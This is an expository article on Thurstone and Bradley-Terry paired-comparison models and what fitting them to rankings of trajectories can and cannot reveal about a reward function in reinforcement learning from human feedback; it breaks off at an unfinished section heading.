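# Thurstone-Mosteller Paired-Comparison Models and What Rankings of Trajectories Reveal About a Reward Function

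## How paired comparisons became a way to learn rewards

A paired-comparison model statistically converts judgments of the form "A is better than B" into numerical scores. Psychologists and statisticians built the main models between the 1920s and the 1950s, largely to measure qualities for which no instrument exists, such as the excellence of handwriting or the taste of food. Machine-learning researchers now use the same models to set goals for artificial agents. They ask people to compare samples of an agent's behaviour and use the answers to fit a reward function, which gives a number to each step the agent takes. They then train the agent to collect as much reward as it can.

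Psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, has produced many results about when scores of this kind exist, what their zero and unit mean, and how to test them. Reward learning adopted the formulas for these scores, but it is less clear whether the results also apply to rewards. That depends on what the formulas originally described.

### Thurstone's inconsistent judge

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone used the inconsistency of people's judgments to measure how far apart items lie on a scale. A judge comparing two specimens of handwriting may say that the first is better on one occasion and that the second is better on another. If a judge prefers A to B in 95 trials out of 100, and B to C in only 55, then A and B probably lie further apart than B and C. If the weaker item never won, the comparisons would give only a rank order, a point the statistician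 Frederick Mosteller also made in *Remarks on the Method of Paired Comparisons* (1951).

Thurstone explained the wavering by supposing that every look at a specimen produces a momentary impression, which he called a "discriminal process" to leave open whether it was mental or physiological. Impressions of one specimen vary from look to look. The position of the most common impression on the scale is the specimen's scale value, or score, and the standard deviation of the impressions is its discriminal dispersion. Some specimens are harder to place than others, and these have a large dispersion whatever their score. *Psychophysical Analysis*, a companion paper from the same year, gives the example of handwriting that is beautiful but unusual, or in German script, which might call up prejudices unrelated to the quality of the writing.

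The law follows in a few steps. The judge receives one impression from each specimen and prefers the specimen with the higher one. If impressions of specimen i follow a normal distribution with mean s_i and standard deviation σ_i, and likewise for j, then the difference between the two impressions is also normal (taking the two impressions to be jointly normal). Its mean is s_i − s_j. Its variance is σ_i² + σ_j² − 2ρσ_iσ_j, where ρ is the correlation between the two impressions in a single judgment. Specimen i wins whenever the difference comes out above zero, so

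P(i over j) = Φ( (s_i − s_j) / √(σ_i² + σ_j² − 2ρσ_iσ_j) )

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Thurstone wrote the equation the other way round, with the score gap on the left, because the experimenter observes the proportion and wants the gap.

The correlation ρ is positive when a judge's generous mood makes both specimens seem better. It can also be negative, when a very fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse. The preference rate also depends on the dispersions. When ρ is zero, specimens one unit apart with dispersions of 1 produce the same 76 percent preference as specimens two units apart with dispersions of 2. Thurstone concluded that differences which judges notice equally often need not be equal.

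Thurstone regarded the normal curve as part of the definition of the scale when there is a single judge. The experimenter spaces the specimens on the scale so that the judge's impressions are normally distributed, then checks that the distance between two specimens stays the same whichever third specimen serves as the reference. When a group of judges each see every pair once, normality is an assumption that could be false. Thurstone thought it was safe as long as prejudices for or against particular features did not split the group.

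The full law has many unknowns relative to the data. Comparing n specimens gives n(n − 1)/2 proportions, each of which supplies one equation. Even if ρ is zero and the experimenter sets one score to 0 and one dispersion to 1, 2(n − 1) unknowns remain. Three specimens give three equations for four unknowns, so at least four specimens are needed. Thurstone therefore described five cases of increasing simplicity, including Case III, which drops the correlation, and Case V, which also makes all dispersions equal.

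### Case V and the Bradley-Terry model

Case V takes the common dispersion as the unit of the scale, which reduces the law to

P(i over j) = Φ( (s_i − s_j) / √2 )

A score gap of 1 gives a preference probability of Φ(0.707) = 0.76, and a 75 percent preference implies a gap of about 0.95. Thurstone recommended this equal-dispersion version for "rather coarse scaling" and warned against assuming equal dispersions without a test.

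Kate Hevner's *An Empirical Study of Three Psychophysical Methods* used the method in an experiment that Thurstone suggested and supervised. Hevner collected one phrase in the handwriting of 320 people, selected 20 specimens that ran from good to bad, and printed all 190 possible pairs. The 370 students who marked the better specimen in each pair were told to consider only neatness and the uniformity of the slant, stems and ovals. Hevner measured the Case V scores downwards from the best specimen, which scored 0, to the worst, which scored 7.69. From these 20 scores, Hevner calculated the proportion of students expected to prefer one specimen to the other in each pair. The calculated proportions were fairly close to the observed ones, with an average error of 0.024.

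The same students also ranked the 20 specimens by merit. Hevner broke each ranking into pairwise preferences and used them to build a second scale, which was linearly related to the first. In a third procedure, students sorted the specimens into eleven graded piles, which gave scores that were nonlinearly related to both scales. This suggests that rankings could replace paired comparisons, at least for handwriting, but that ratings could not.

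In 1951, Mosteller showed that Case V does not require zero correlation. The correlation only has to be the same for every pair, because it then changes the variance of every difference by the same factor and so affects only the unit of the scale. This is a much weaker requirement. Mosteller could readily imagine a set of attitude questions with correlations of 0.34, 0.38 and 0.42, but could hardly imagine a set with no correlations. He also showed that the usual way of computing the scores is a least-squares solution, and noted that the individuals who make the comparisons "need not be people".

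The other standard model came from outside psychology. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, for use in experiments such as taste tests. They gave each item a positive "worth" π_i and set the probability that i beats j at π_i/(π_i + π_j). With the score s_i defined as the logarithm of the worth, this becomes

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j))

In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of preferring i (the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities) equal the difference in scores. A gap of 1 means odds of 2.7 to 1, or a probability of 0.73. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.76 of Thurstone's Case V because the two models use different units. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) report in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that the fits are usually very similar after adjusting for the difference in units.

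The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already used the formula for chess players in the late 1920s, and Bradley and Terry found it independently. Their paper added a full statistical method around it. As Bradley (1982) describes in *Paired Comparisons*, the method estimates the worths by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed choices most probable, and tests whether the items differ at all. Bradley soon added a test of whether the model fits. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same formula from an axiom about choice, which is why many authors call it the Bradley-Terry-Luce model.

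### Putting a trajectory in the specimen's place

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. To illustrate its vocabulary, suppose a robot has to carry a cup from the kitchen to a desk, with a pale carpet in between.

At each moment the robot is in some state (here, its position) and takes an action (a step in some direction). A policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The reward function gives each step a number, for example −1 for every step, a further −3 for a step across the carpet, and a further +5 for the step that reaches the desk. A trajectory is the full record of states and actions, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it. The route around the carpet takes four steps and has a return of −4 + 5 = 1. The route across the carpet takes two steps and has a return of −2 − 3 + 5 = 0. A policy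 that goes around the carpet eight times in ten has an expected return of 0.8. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer writes down the reward function, and the agent searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

Reward learning is for cases in which nobody can write the function down but people can recognise good behaviour. A ranker looks at two trajectories and says which is better. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the prevalent method, which takes the Bradley-Terry formula and makes two replacements. The item becomes a trajectory τ, and its score becomes its return R(τ):

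P(τ_1 over τ_2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(τ_1) − R(τ_2)))

The two routes' returns differ by 1, so the model predicts that a ranker with these rewards in mind will prefer the route around the carpet 73 percent of the time. Learning works backward from the choices to find the reward function that makes them most probable.

With this substitution, the model can score trajectories that no ranker has seen, because a reward function assigns numbers to steps. Thurstone's scale covers only the items compared, so when Hevner fitted one number to each of twenty specimens, the result could not score a new one. Learning a reward function requires a stronger assumption, that the ranker's opinion of the whole trajectory behaves like a sum over its parts. The predictions also depend on the form of the sum. Many tasks discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor for every step of delay. With a factor of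 0.9, the returns in the example become 0.21 and −0.40, and the predicted preference falls from 73 to 65 percent.

### From robot swarms to language models

Kaufmann and colleagues trace preference-based reinforcement learning to two independent papers of 2011, one of them by Riad Akrour and colleagues. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) extended the approach. It was motivated by swarm robotics, where the desired behaviour exists only in the swarm as a whole and an expert can hardly specify a reward for one robot. The robot demonstrates a policy, the expert says whether the result is better or worse than the best so far, and the algorithm updates its model of the expert's preferences and proposes a new policy. A couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy on two small test problems.

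This early work scored trajectories without a paired-comparison model. Akrour and colleagues described a trajectory by the fraction of time the robot spent in each of a set of sensor-and-motor states, and defined its utility as a weighted sum of those fractions. In the framework they extended, the weights are fitted so that each preferred trajectory should outscore its rival by a fixed margin, with a penalty for every shortfall. This method does not model the probability of a preference, so it does not use Thurstone's idea that the frequency of disagreement measures distance.

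That idea returned with Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. Each clip showed a segment of a trajectory, one to two seconds long. The team trained a neural network to predict rewards, added up its predictions over each segment, and put the two sums into the Bradley-Terry formula. Training adjusted the network so that the formula matched people's choices. They compared the result to the Elo ratings of chess players, in which a difference in points predicts who will win. Between 30 minutes and five hours of human time was enough for most of the tasks they tried. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which it is unclear how to write a reward function by hand.

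Christiano and colleagues built some assumptions about the ranker into their model. They did not discount rewards within a clip, which amounts to assuming that people do not care when something happens in it. They also assumed a 10 percent chance that a person answers at random, because people still make mistakes when one clip is far better than the other. This caps the predicted preference at 95 percent.

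Language models simplified the setting further. The prompt serves as the state and the whole response as one action, so a trajectory is a prompt with its response, and its return is a single reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard training sequence. Developers first train a model to imitate good answers written by people. They then collect comparisons between pairs of answers to the same prompt and fit a reward model to them, often a copy of the language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses with high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. In one of the paper's example comparisons, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and the person preferred another model's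 answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the information might be out of date.

The Bradley-Terry model of 1952 remains the usual choice. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) calls it the predominant approach to learning from comparisons, and *From Weights to Words* (2026) starts from it as the standard model behind current methods. Thurstone's model is also still used, including with judges that are not people, which Mosteller had allowed for. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), researchers had language models choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a Thurstonian model to the choices. This produced 28 scales, one for each combination of language model and subject area, and each predicted more than 85 percent of the held-out choices.

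### What comparisons can recover

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data from the assumed model would determine it, apart from stated changes that would not affect the data. If someone reports how much taller each member of a family is than each of the others, the differences in height are identifiable, but the heights themselves are not, no matter how many such reports there are.

Similarly, adding 10 to every score in a paired-comparison model changes no difference between scores and therefore no probability. Liu and colleagues state that, for reward models, this means only differences in reward are identifiable. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalized the learned reward to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation before training the agent on it.

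The gap can be wider with trajectories. If every route the ranker sees ends at the desk, the +5 for arriving appears in both returns and cancels. A reward of −50 for arriving would produce exactly the same comparisons. Yet a robot that can stay in the kitchen without penalty would set off for the desk under the first reward function and stay put under the second. Identifiability also depends on an assumed model, which may be wrong. Pukdee and colleagues point out that the usual statistical guarantees assume true scores exist, but comparisons from human annotators or AI labelling systems need not come from any underlying score.

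### Assumptions that came with the formulas

The scale was the final result for Thurstone and Hevner, but reward learning uses it to train an agent. Kaufmann and colleagues note that this differs from predicting further comparisons, and that the mismatch can lead to poor policies. Four assumptions that caused little trouble with handwriting therefore matter more in reward learning.

Hevner's specimens stayed fixed, and every student judged the same 20. In the procedure of Christiano and colleagues, the policy keeps changing while people are still comparing clips. Later clips therefore come from an agent that has trained on the reward function learned from earlier comparisons.

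The models also require errors that are independent and centred on zero. Bradley and Terry's likelihood multiplies the probabilities of separate judgments, which is correct only if one judgment does not influence another. If rankers overrate a certain kind of item on average, such as confident answers, the excess becomes part of its score, and collecting more comparisons makes the inflated score more precise but does not correct it.

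Pooling several people's answers assumes that one scale fits them all, which can mislead when their preferences differ. In an experiment reported in Bradley and Terry's paper, two judges each compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, five times for each pair. The first judge chose the first diet in one of ten comparisons, and the second judge chose it in seven of ten. When both judges' choices are added together, the three diets have 8, 12 and 10 wins. These totals suggest near-indifference, which isn't an accurate description of either judge's preferences.

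The last assumption is that the result affects neither the items nor the rankers. Thurstone did not include it among the six assumptions behind the law that he listed in *Psychophysical Analysis*. He had no reason to, since winning a comparison does not change a handwriting specimen, and the students in Hevner's experiment gained nothing by picking one specimen over another. But training changes an agent in whatever way raises its score, and when the ranker is a model, its choices may help determine the reward function on which it or its successors will train.

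## Choosing the curve that links scores to choices

In both Thurstone's Case V and the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of preferring one item to another depends only on the difference between their scores. The models differ in their link function, the curve that turns this difference into a probability. Anyone who fits a reward function to comparisons must choose a link function or use a method that doesn't need one. The choice affects the size of the fitted differences in reward.

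### Two curves from two kinds of noise

Both curves follow from Thurstone's idea of momentary impressions. The impression of item i is s_i + X_i, where s_i is the score and X_i is random noise. Item i beats item j when s_i + X_i is greater than s_j + X_j, which means that X_j − X_i is less than the score gap s_i − s_j. The link function therefore gives the probability that the difference between the two noise terms is less than a given score gap.

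Independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 gives the Case V curve, Φ((s_i − s_j)/√2).

The logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model follows from noise with a Gumbel distribution, also known as the double exponential, for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−e^−x). This distribution is lopsided, with a longer tail on the high side. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives a short proof of the connection, which Holman and Marley had found earlier. A Gumbel variable is minus the logarithm of an exponential variable Y, which is the waiting time for an event that is equally likely at every moment. With v_i = e^(s_i), the impression of item i becomes log(v_i/Y_i), so i wins when Y_i/v_i is smaller than Y_j/v_j. This is like a race between two alarm clocks that ring at random, at average rates v_i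 and v_j. The chance that clock i rings first is its share of the total rate:

P(i over j) = v_i / (v_i + v_j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j))

The noise can come from differences between people as well as from one person's wavering. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, suppose that every response has a true utility, to which each annotator adds a fixed personal bias. Each annotator would always give the same answer, but a randomly chosen annotator's answer is still uncertain. The curve is logistic if the biases are independent Gumbel variables with the same spread, and normal if the difference between two biases is normal. We therefore can't tell from the curve's shape whether individuals waver or disagree with each other.

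These derivations show what each curve assumes, but not which assumption is true. Although Thurstone made normality part of the definition of his scale, he suggested that researchers try triangular and other distributions and compare the discrepancies between observed and predicted proportions. He wrote that a rectangular distribution would produce large discrepancies. He thought that proving the normal curve produced the smallest ones would be "perhaps the most fundamental discovery" in psychological measurement. Without such proof, he kept the normal curve because its scores agreed closely with the data.

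### Where the curves diverge

Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each 90 percent of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, each preference means odds of 9 to 1. Log-odds add, so A should beat C with odds of 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, or 98.8 percent of the time. In Case V, a 90 percent preference means a gap of 1.28 standard deviations of the noise difference. The gap between A and C is twice that, or 2.56, so A should beat C 99.5 percent of the time.

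These predictions are hard to tell apart with data. Hevner's handwriting experiment had 370 participants. If that many people compared A with C, C would win four or five times under Bradley-Terry and about twice under Case V. Dawkins's 1969 model, which uses a third curve, predicts that A would win 98.0 percent of the time. Yellott reports that all three models fit Dawkins's large collection of paired comparisons very well.

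Allowing for careless answers can matter more than choosing between normal and logistic noise. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10 percent of answers are random, which changes the link function to 0.05 plus 0.9 times the logistic curve. An observed preference of 90 percent then implies odds of 17 to 1 among attentive answers, and the prediction for A over C drops to 94.7 percent.

Reward learning works in the opposite direction, inferring score gaps from preferences. The table shows the gap each curve assigns to a given preference. Gaps for the normal curve are measured in standard deviations of the noise difference.

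| Preference | Logistic gap | Normal gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.67 | 1.63 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.28 | 1.71 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.33 | 1.98 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 3.09 | 2.24 |

The choice of curve matters most for large gaps between scores. As the preference rises from 0.75 to 0.999, the gap grows 6.3-fold under the logistic curve but only 4.6-fold under the normal curve. If the ratio between the two gaps were constant, the curves would differ only in their unit. The data are also least informative about large gaps, since at a preference of 0.999 only one judgment in a thousand goes to the weaker item.

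### What pairs and triples reveal about the noise

Yellott studied whether one can tell from choices what kind of noise produced them. Apart from some technical exclusions, Yellott considered every model in which the noise terms are independent and have the same distribution for all items. Two such models can produce exactly the same sets of paired-comparison probabilities if and only if the difference between two items' noise terms has the same distribution in both models, up to a change of unit.

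This leaves the noise distribution partly undetermined. The mirror image of Gumbel noise, with its longer tail on the low side, also produces the logistic curve, and so do some unusual distributions. Normal noise is an exception, because Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that if the difference between two independent noise terms is normal, each term must be normal too. Thurstone seems to have assumed this in 1927.

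Choices among three or more items reveal more about the noise than choices between pairs. Luce's choice axiom implies that the probability of choosing an item from any set is its worth divided by the total worth of the set. The odds of choosing coffee over tea, for example, stay the same when milk is also on offer. For pairs, the axiom is equivalent to the Bradley-Terry model, which several kinds of noise can produce. Yellott proved that only Gumbel noise satisfies the axiom when people also choose from sets of three.

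In the earlier example, A, B and C have Bradley-Terry worths of 81, 9 and 1. With Gumbel noise, a person choosing the best of the three picks C one time in 91, or 1.1 percent of the time. Mirror-image Gumbel noise gives the same probabilities for every pair, but the person picks C from the three only 0.23 percent of the time.

Yellott also found a more intuitive condition that singles out Gumbel noise. A host lets a guest choose one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. If the host instead offers ten identical servings of each, it seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should stay the same. Among the models in Yellott's class, only those with Gumbel noise guarantee this for every set of options and every number of copies.

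These results require the noise terms to be independent. If the terms may be correlated, no choice data can identify their distribution, because any noise that all the items share cancels out. Even when the noise is independent, choices among three items don't always determine its distribution, apart from its origin and unit. Yellott had conjectured that they would, but gave a counterexample in a later note. The results for normal and Gumbel noise still hold. A reward model fitted only to pairs avoids the problem, since it uses only the distribution of noise differences.

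### When data can determine the curve

Economists call a model with an unspecified increasing link function a strong utility model, which belongs to a wider family named after the psychophysicist Gustav Fechner. *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets* (Ryan, 2015) sets out two conditions that Gerard Debreu proved in 1958 to be sufficient for a strong utility model.

The quadruple condition requires that, for any four items A, B, C and D, the probability of A over B is at least that of C over D exactly when the probability of A over C is at least that of B over D. Any model based on score differences has this property, because s_A − s_B ≥ s_C − s_D is a rearrangement of s_A − s_C ≥ s_B − s_D. The solvability condition requires items at every intermediate level. For example, if A beats one item 60 percent of the time and another 80 percent of the time, then for every percentage in between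 there must be an item that A beats exactly that often. Scott showed in 1964 that the quadruple condition is not sufficient on its own.

When items are this plentiful, the choice probabilities determine the curve up to a change of unit. Suppose two sets of scores, each with its own curve, fit the same probabilities. Larger gaps in one set must then match larger gaps in the other, so some increasing function m converts the first set's gaps into the second's. The gap from A to C is the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C, so m(x + y) must equal m(x) + m(y). The only increasing functions with this property multiply every gap by a constant. The two sets of scores can therefore differ only in origin and unit, and a change of unit stretches the curve by the same factor.

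With only a few items, the data constrain the choice of curve much less. Suppose A beats B and B beats C 90 percent of the time, and A beats C 98.8 percent of the time. Bradley-Terry fits these rates perfectly, but so does any other suitable curve that passes through 90 percent at a score gap of one unit and 98.8 percent at a gap of two.

There may also be no single curve that links scores to choices. Ryan notes that people rarely choose an option that is transparently worse than the alternative. A lottery ticket with a $101 prize is worth barely more than an otherwise identical ticket with a $100 prize, yet nearly everyone would take the first. Under a strong utility model, such a small difference in utility would split choices almost evenly. Unequal dispersions also rule out a single curve.

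Reward learning involves many items but few comparisons of each. Sun and colleagues contrast it with a public leaderboard on which people had compared 130 language models more than 1.7 million times. In reward modelling, annotators typically compare each response only once, so no pair has an observed proportion to compare with a curve's prediction. A reward model predicts the score from a numerical representation of the prompt and response, so comparisons of some responses help estimate the scores of others. Sun and colleagues proved that, under smoothness conditions and assuming the logistic curve is correct, a neural network fitted in this way approaches the true preference probabilities as the data grow.

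### Learning with an unknown curve

One remedy is to learn the curve along with the scores. Kallus (2025) does this for language models in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, assuming only that preferences depend on the difference in reward through some fixed increasing curve. He aims to find the policy with the highest expected reward within a set statistical distance of the original model.

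Some of what the comparisons leave undetermined does not affect this policy. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the policy unchanged. Multiplying all rewards by ten would normally make training move the model further, but the fixed limit on how far it can move prevents this. Kallus shows that comparisons can identify the best policy if there are at least three possible responses and the reward gaps are varied enough. The proof uses the same argument about adding gaps.

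Kallus developed three methods. The curve-fitting method alternates between fitting an increasing curve to the comparisons and adjusting the policy. The averaging method estimates the win rate at each score gap from comparisons with similar gaps. The third method pairs a comparison won by its second response with one won by its first. It adjusts the policy so that the second response's score minus the first's is larger in the comparison the second response won.

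Kallus tested these methods in a simulation against direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO is a popular technique that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and it assumes the logistic curve. Each of the 1,000 runs used 1,000 comparisons among ten actions. The preferences came from an even mixture of two logistic curves, one shifted left and the other right. With no shift, the mixture is an ordinary logistic curve. With the largest shift, it stays near 50 percent for small gaps and then rises steeply, as it would for a ranker who notices only large differences.

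All the methods did well with no shift. As the shift grew, DPO's reward fell, while the averaging method performed best throughout. The curve-fitting method achieved less reward but was nearly as good at large shifts as at small ones. The method based on pairs of comparisons worked well only when the shift was small, because its practical version also relies on a logistic formula.

Kallus also ran a small test on a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, using 5,000 prompts and treating another model's scores as the true reward. The results over four runs were broadly similar, but the averaging and curve-fitting methods were less stable, and the method based on pairs of comparisons was the steadiest of the three. A formula generated the preferences in both tests, so they show that a wrong curve can do damage but don't measure how far human preferences depart from the logistic curve.

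### Learning from the winner alone

*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) avoids estimating the size of reward differences. Its algorithm makes a small random change to the policy's parameters and runs both the old and the new policy. A ranker then compares the resulting trajectories, several times if possible. If the new policy wins the majority of comparisons, the algorithm moves the parameters in the direction of the change, and otherwise in the opposite direction. The link function only has to be smooth, symmetric and strictly increasing.

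Zhang and Ying tested the algorithm on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with 50 random seeds. In one condition, the artificial ranker followed the logistic curve. In the other, the probability of a preference rose linearly with the difference in return until it reached 100 percent. Three of the four rival methods assumed the logistic curve in both conditions. One of these, ZPG, resembles Sign-SZPO but uses the curve to estimate how much better the new policy is. The fourth rival, an evolution strategy, keeps whichever policy the ranker prefers and needs no curve. The table gives the average return of the final policies.

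| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model with reinforcement learning | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |

Sign-SZPO lost about 50 points on each robot under the linear curve, while ZPG lost 388 and 248. Zhang and Ying attribute ZPG's losses to the mismatch. The mismatch may not fully explain them, because the evolution strategy assumes no curve and still lost 415 points on Hopper. One ranker's answers may have been more informative than the other's. The method with a separate reward model did very badly even with the right curve, so the wrong curve was not its main problem.

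The algorithm is only guaranteed to converge towards a policy that small changes no longer improve, which may not be the best policy. The guarantee also includes an error that shrinks only if the ranker compares large batches of trajectories, because when outcomes depend on chance, the better policy can lose most single comparisons. The simulated robots moved almost predictably, so one pair of trajectories per update was enough.

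### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that reward models for language models often do not need the right curve. A reward function used to pick out good responses only has to rank responses correctly. For example, a developer might generate 20 answers to a question and show the user only the one with the highest reward. Squashing or stretching the reward scale would not change which answer comes first.

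On this view, the Bradley-Terry model is one of several ways to learn the order, and an ordinary yes-or-no classifier is another. Sun and colleagues compared the two in more than 12,000 runs covering six language models, two datasets and six levels of annotation noise. They concluded that classifiers are an effective and more flexible alternative.

When an action can lead to several different trajectories, its expected return depends on the sizes of the gaps between their rewards, so knowing their order is not enough. Order is also not enough for the usual training of language models, which balances reward against a penalty for drifting from the original model. Kallus points out that two reward functions can agree on the better response in every pair and still lead to different policies.

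With the standard penalty, training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose two responses start out equally likely, and the developer sets β for each curve so that a 75 percent preference leads to odds of 3 to 1 after training. A 99.9 percent preference then leads to odds of 999 to 1 with rewards from the logistic curve, but about 153 to 1 with rewards from the normal curve.

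## Collecting comparisons and fitting scores

After choosing a link function, a researcher finds the scores that best reproduce the rankers' choices. Suppose rankers judge three trajectories, A, B and C, comparing each pair 100 times. They prefer A to B 69 times, B to C 69 times and A to C 84 times.

### Averaging the normal deviates

Mosteller's least-squares solution for Case V needs only a table of the normal distribution and some averaging. The first step converts each proportion into a normal deviate, the point below which that share of a standard normal distribution lies. For example, 0.69 becomes 0.50 and 0.84 becomes 0.99. Each deviate estimates the gap between two scores, measured in standard deviations of the difference between two impressions. The second step averages the deviates in each row.

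| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| B | −0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | −0.99 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |

The row averages are the scores, and they minimize the sum of squared differences between the deviates and the fitted gaps. The deviates in this example are nearly consistent, since those for A over B and B over C add up to 0.992 and the direct deviate for A over C is 0.994. Real data are less consistent, and averaging spreads the inconsistency over all the scores. Multiplying the scores by √2 converts them to Thurstone's unit, the dispersion of a single item's impressions, and gives 0.70, 0 and −0.70.

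The method works poorly for lopsided pairs. If A had beaten C 100 times out of 100, the deviate would be infinite. Going from 98 wins to 99 raises the deviate by 0.27, while going from 50 to 51 raises it by only 0.03. Researchers usually discarded deviates beyond about 2.0 and averaged the rest. Mosteller knew that giving unreliable deviates less weight would be better, but the calculations seemed "unmercifully extensive" in 1951.

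### Maximum likelihood

Computers have removed that obstacle, and the usual method is now maximum likelihood. For the Bradley-Terry model, it chooses the scores that maximise

log L = Σ w_ij log( 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j)) )

where w_ij is the number of times i beat j, and the sum runs over every ordered pair. At the maximum, each item's expected number of wins equals its observed number. A won 153 of its 200 comparisons, and scores of 0.82, 0 and −0.82 reproduce this total, with 69.3 expected wins over B and 83.7 over C. These scores are about 1.6 times Mosteller's because the logistic curve has a different unit.

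*MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) describes a simple method, going back to Zermelo, for finding the maximum. It computes worths, whose logarithms are the scores, and starts each worth at 1. Each pass replaces an item's worth with its number of wins divided by the sum, over its comparisons, of 1/(the item's worth + its opponent's worth). The first pass gives worths of 1.53, 1.00 and 0.47, and later passes approach the ratio 2.26 to 1 to 0.44. The method is reliable but can be slow. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) presents an equally simple method that reaches the same answer, in some cases over a hundred times faster.

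The scores are still fairly uncertain after 300 judgments. The large-sample formulas that Bradley gives imply a standard error of about 0.18 for the gap of 0.82 between A and B.

For a reward model, each comparison adds a loss of −log P, where P is the probability the model assigns to the observed choice. Training adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to reduce the total loss, which raises the likelihood of the observed choices.

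### When no finite score fits

In 1957 Lester Ford found that the Bradley-Terry likelihood has a single, finite maximum exactly when, for every division of the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other. Equivalently, if one draws an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison, one can follow arrows from any item to any other.

Data can violate the condition in two ways. If nobody has compared an item in one group with an item in the other, the data can't determine the gap between the groups. If one group has won every comparison with the other, the likelihood has no maximum. Hunter explains that doubling the worth of every item in the winning group leaves the predictions within each group unchanged and makes every observed win between the groups more probable, so the likelihood rises with each doubling.

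Items within a group can still be compared when the gap between groups is infinite. Bradley illustrates this with a taste test of four versions of a product, supposing that the second and third versions always beat the first and fourth. The first and fourth then have worths of zero relative to the other two. But rankers preferred the fourth to the first 34 times out of 57, so the odds between these two are still 34 to 23 in favor of the fourth.

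Not every pair needs a direct comparison. In the taste test, nobody compared the third version with the fourth. Their fitted worths, 0.229 and 0.143, come from comparisons with the other two versions and predict that 62 percent of tasters would prefer the third.

### One judgment per pair

Suppose that rankers judge each pair of trajectories only once, and prefer A to B, B to C and A to C. If A, B and C have scores of s, 0 and −s, the Bradley-Terry likelihood of these answers is 0.47 when s is 1, 0.76 when s is 2 and 0.987 when s is 5. The likelihood keeps rising towards 1 as the scores spread apart, so the answers determine the order of the trajectories but not the size of the gaps between their scores.

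If the true preference rates were 69, 69 and 84 percent, three independent judgments, one per pair, would be consistent with some order 84 percent of the time, and the fitted gaps would be infinite. Otherwise the judgments would form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Each trajectory would then have one win, and the fitted scores would all be equal.

In practice, computers return finite scores because something other than the data stops the scores from growing. One example is regularisation, which penalises large values. The table shows the result of subtracting λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores from the log-likelihood. Every row uses the same answers.

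| Penalty λ | Fitted scores of A, B and C | Predicted preference for A over B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.76, 0, −1.76 | 85% |
| 0.01 | 3.39, 0, −3.39 | 97% |
| 0.001 | 5.25, 0, −5.25 | 99.5% |

Developers can also stop training early. With simple gradient training and no penalty, each tenfold increase in training time eventually adds about 2.3 to the gap between A and B, so the reported size of the reward depends on when the developer stopped.

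*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) shows the same effect in reward models that are trained on graded answers and use thresholds to separate the grades. Without regularisation, the rewards grew throughout training. A penalty on the thresholds kept them stable, and a stronger penalty made them slightly smaller.

Pairs with few judgments can also mislead the policy. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, consider three actions with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Rankers compare the first action with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The third action has a 27 percent chance of winning that comparison. If it does, maximum likelihood scores it infinitely higher than the first action, and a policy trained on those scores chooses the third action, even though its true reward is 0.

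Zhu and colleagues connect this to the known tendency of reward models to perform worse on new comparisons after one pass through the data. Their remedy gradually replaces the recorded answers with the model's predicted probabilities. The predictions for frequently compared pairs can still approach the observed proportions, while rarely compared pairs have little influence.

### Features in place of repeats

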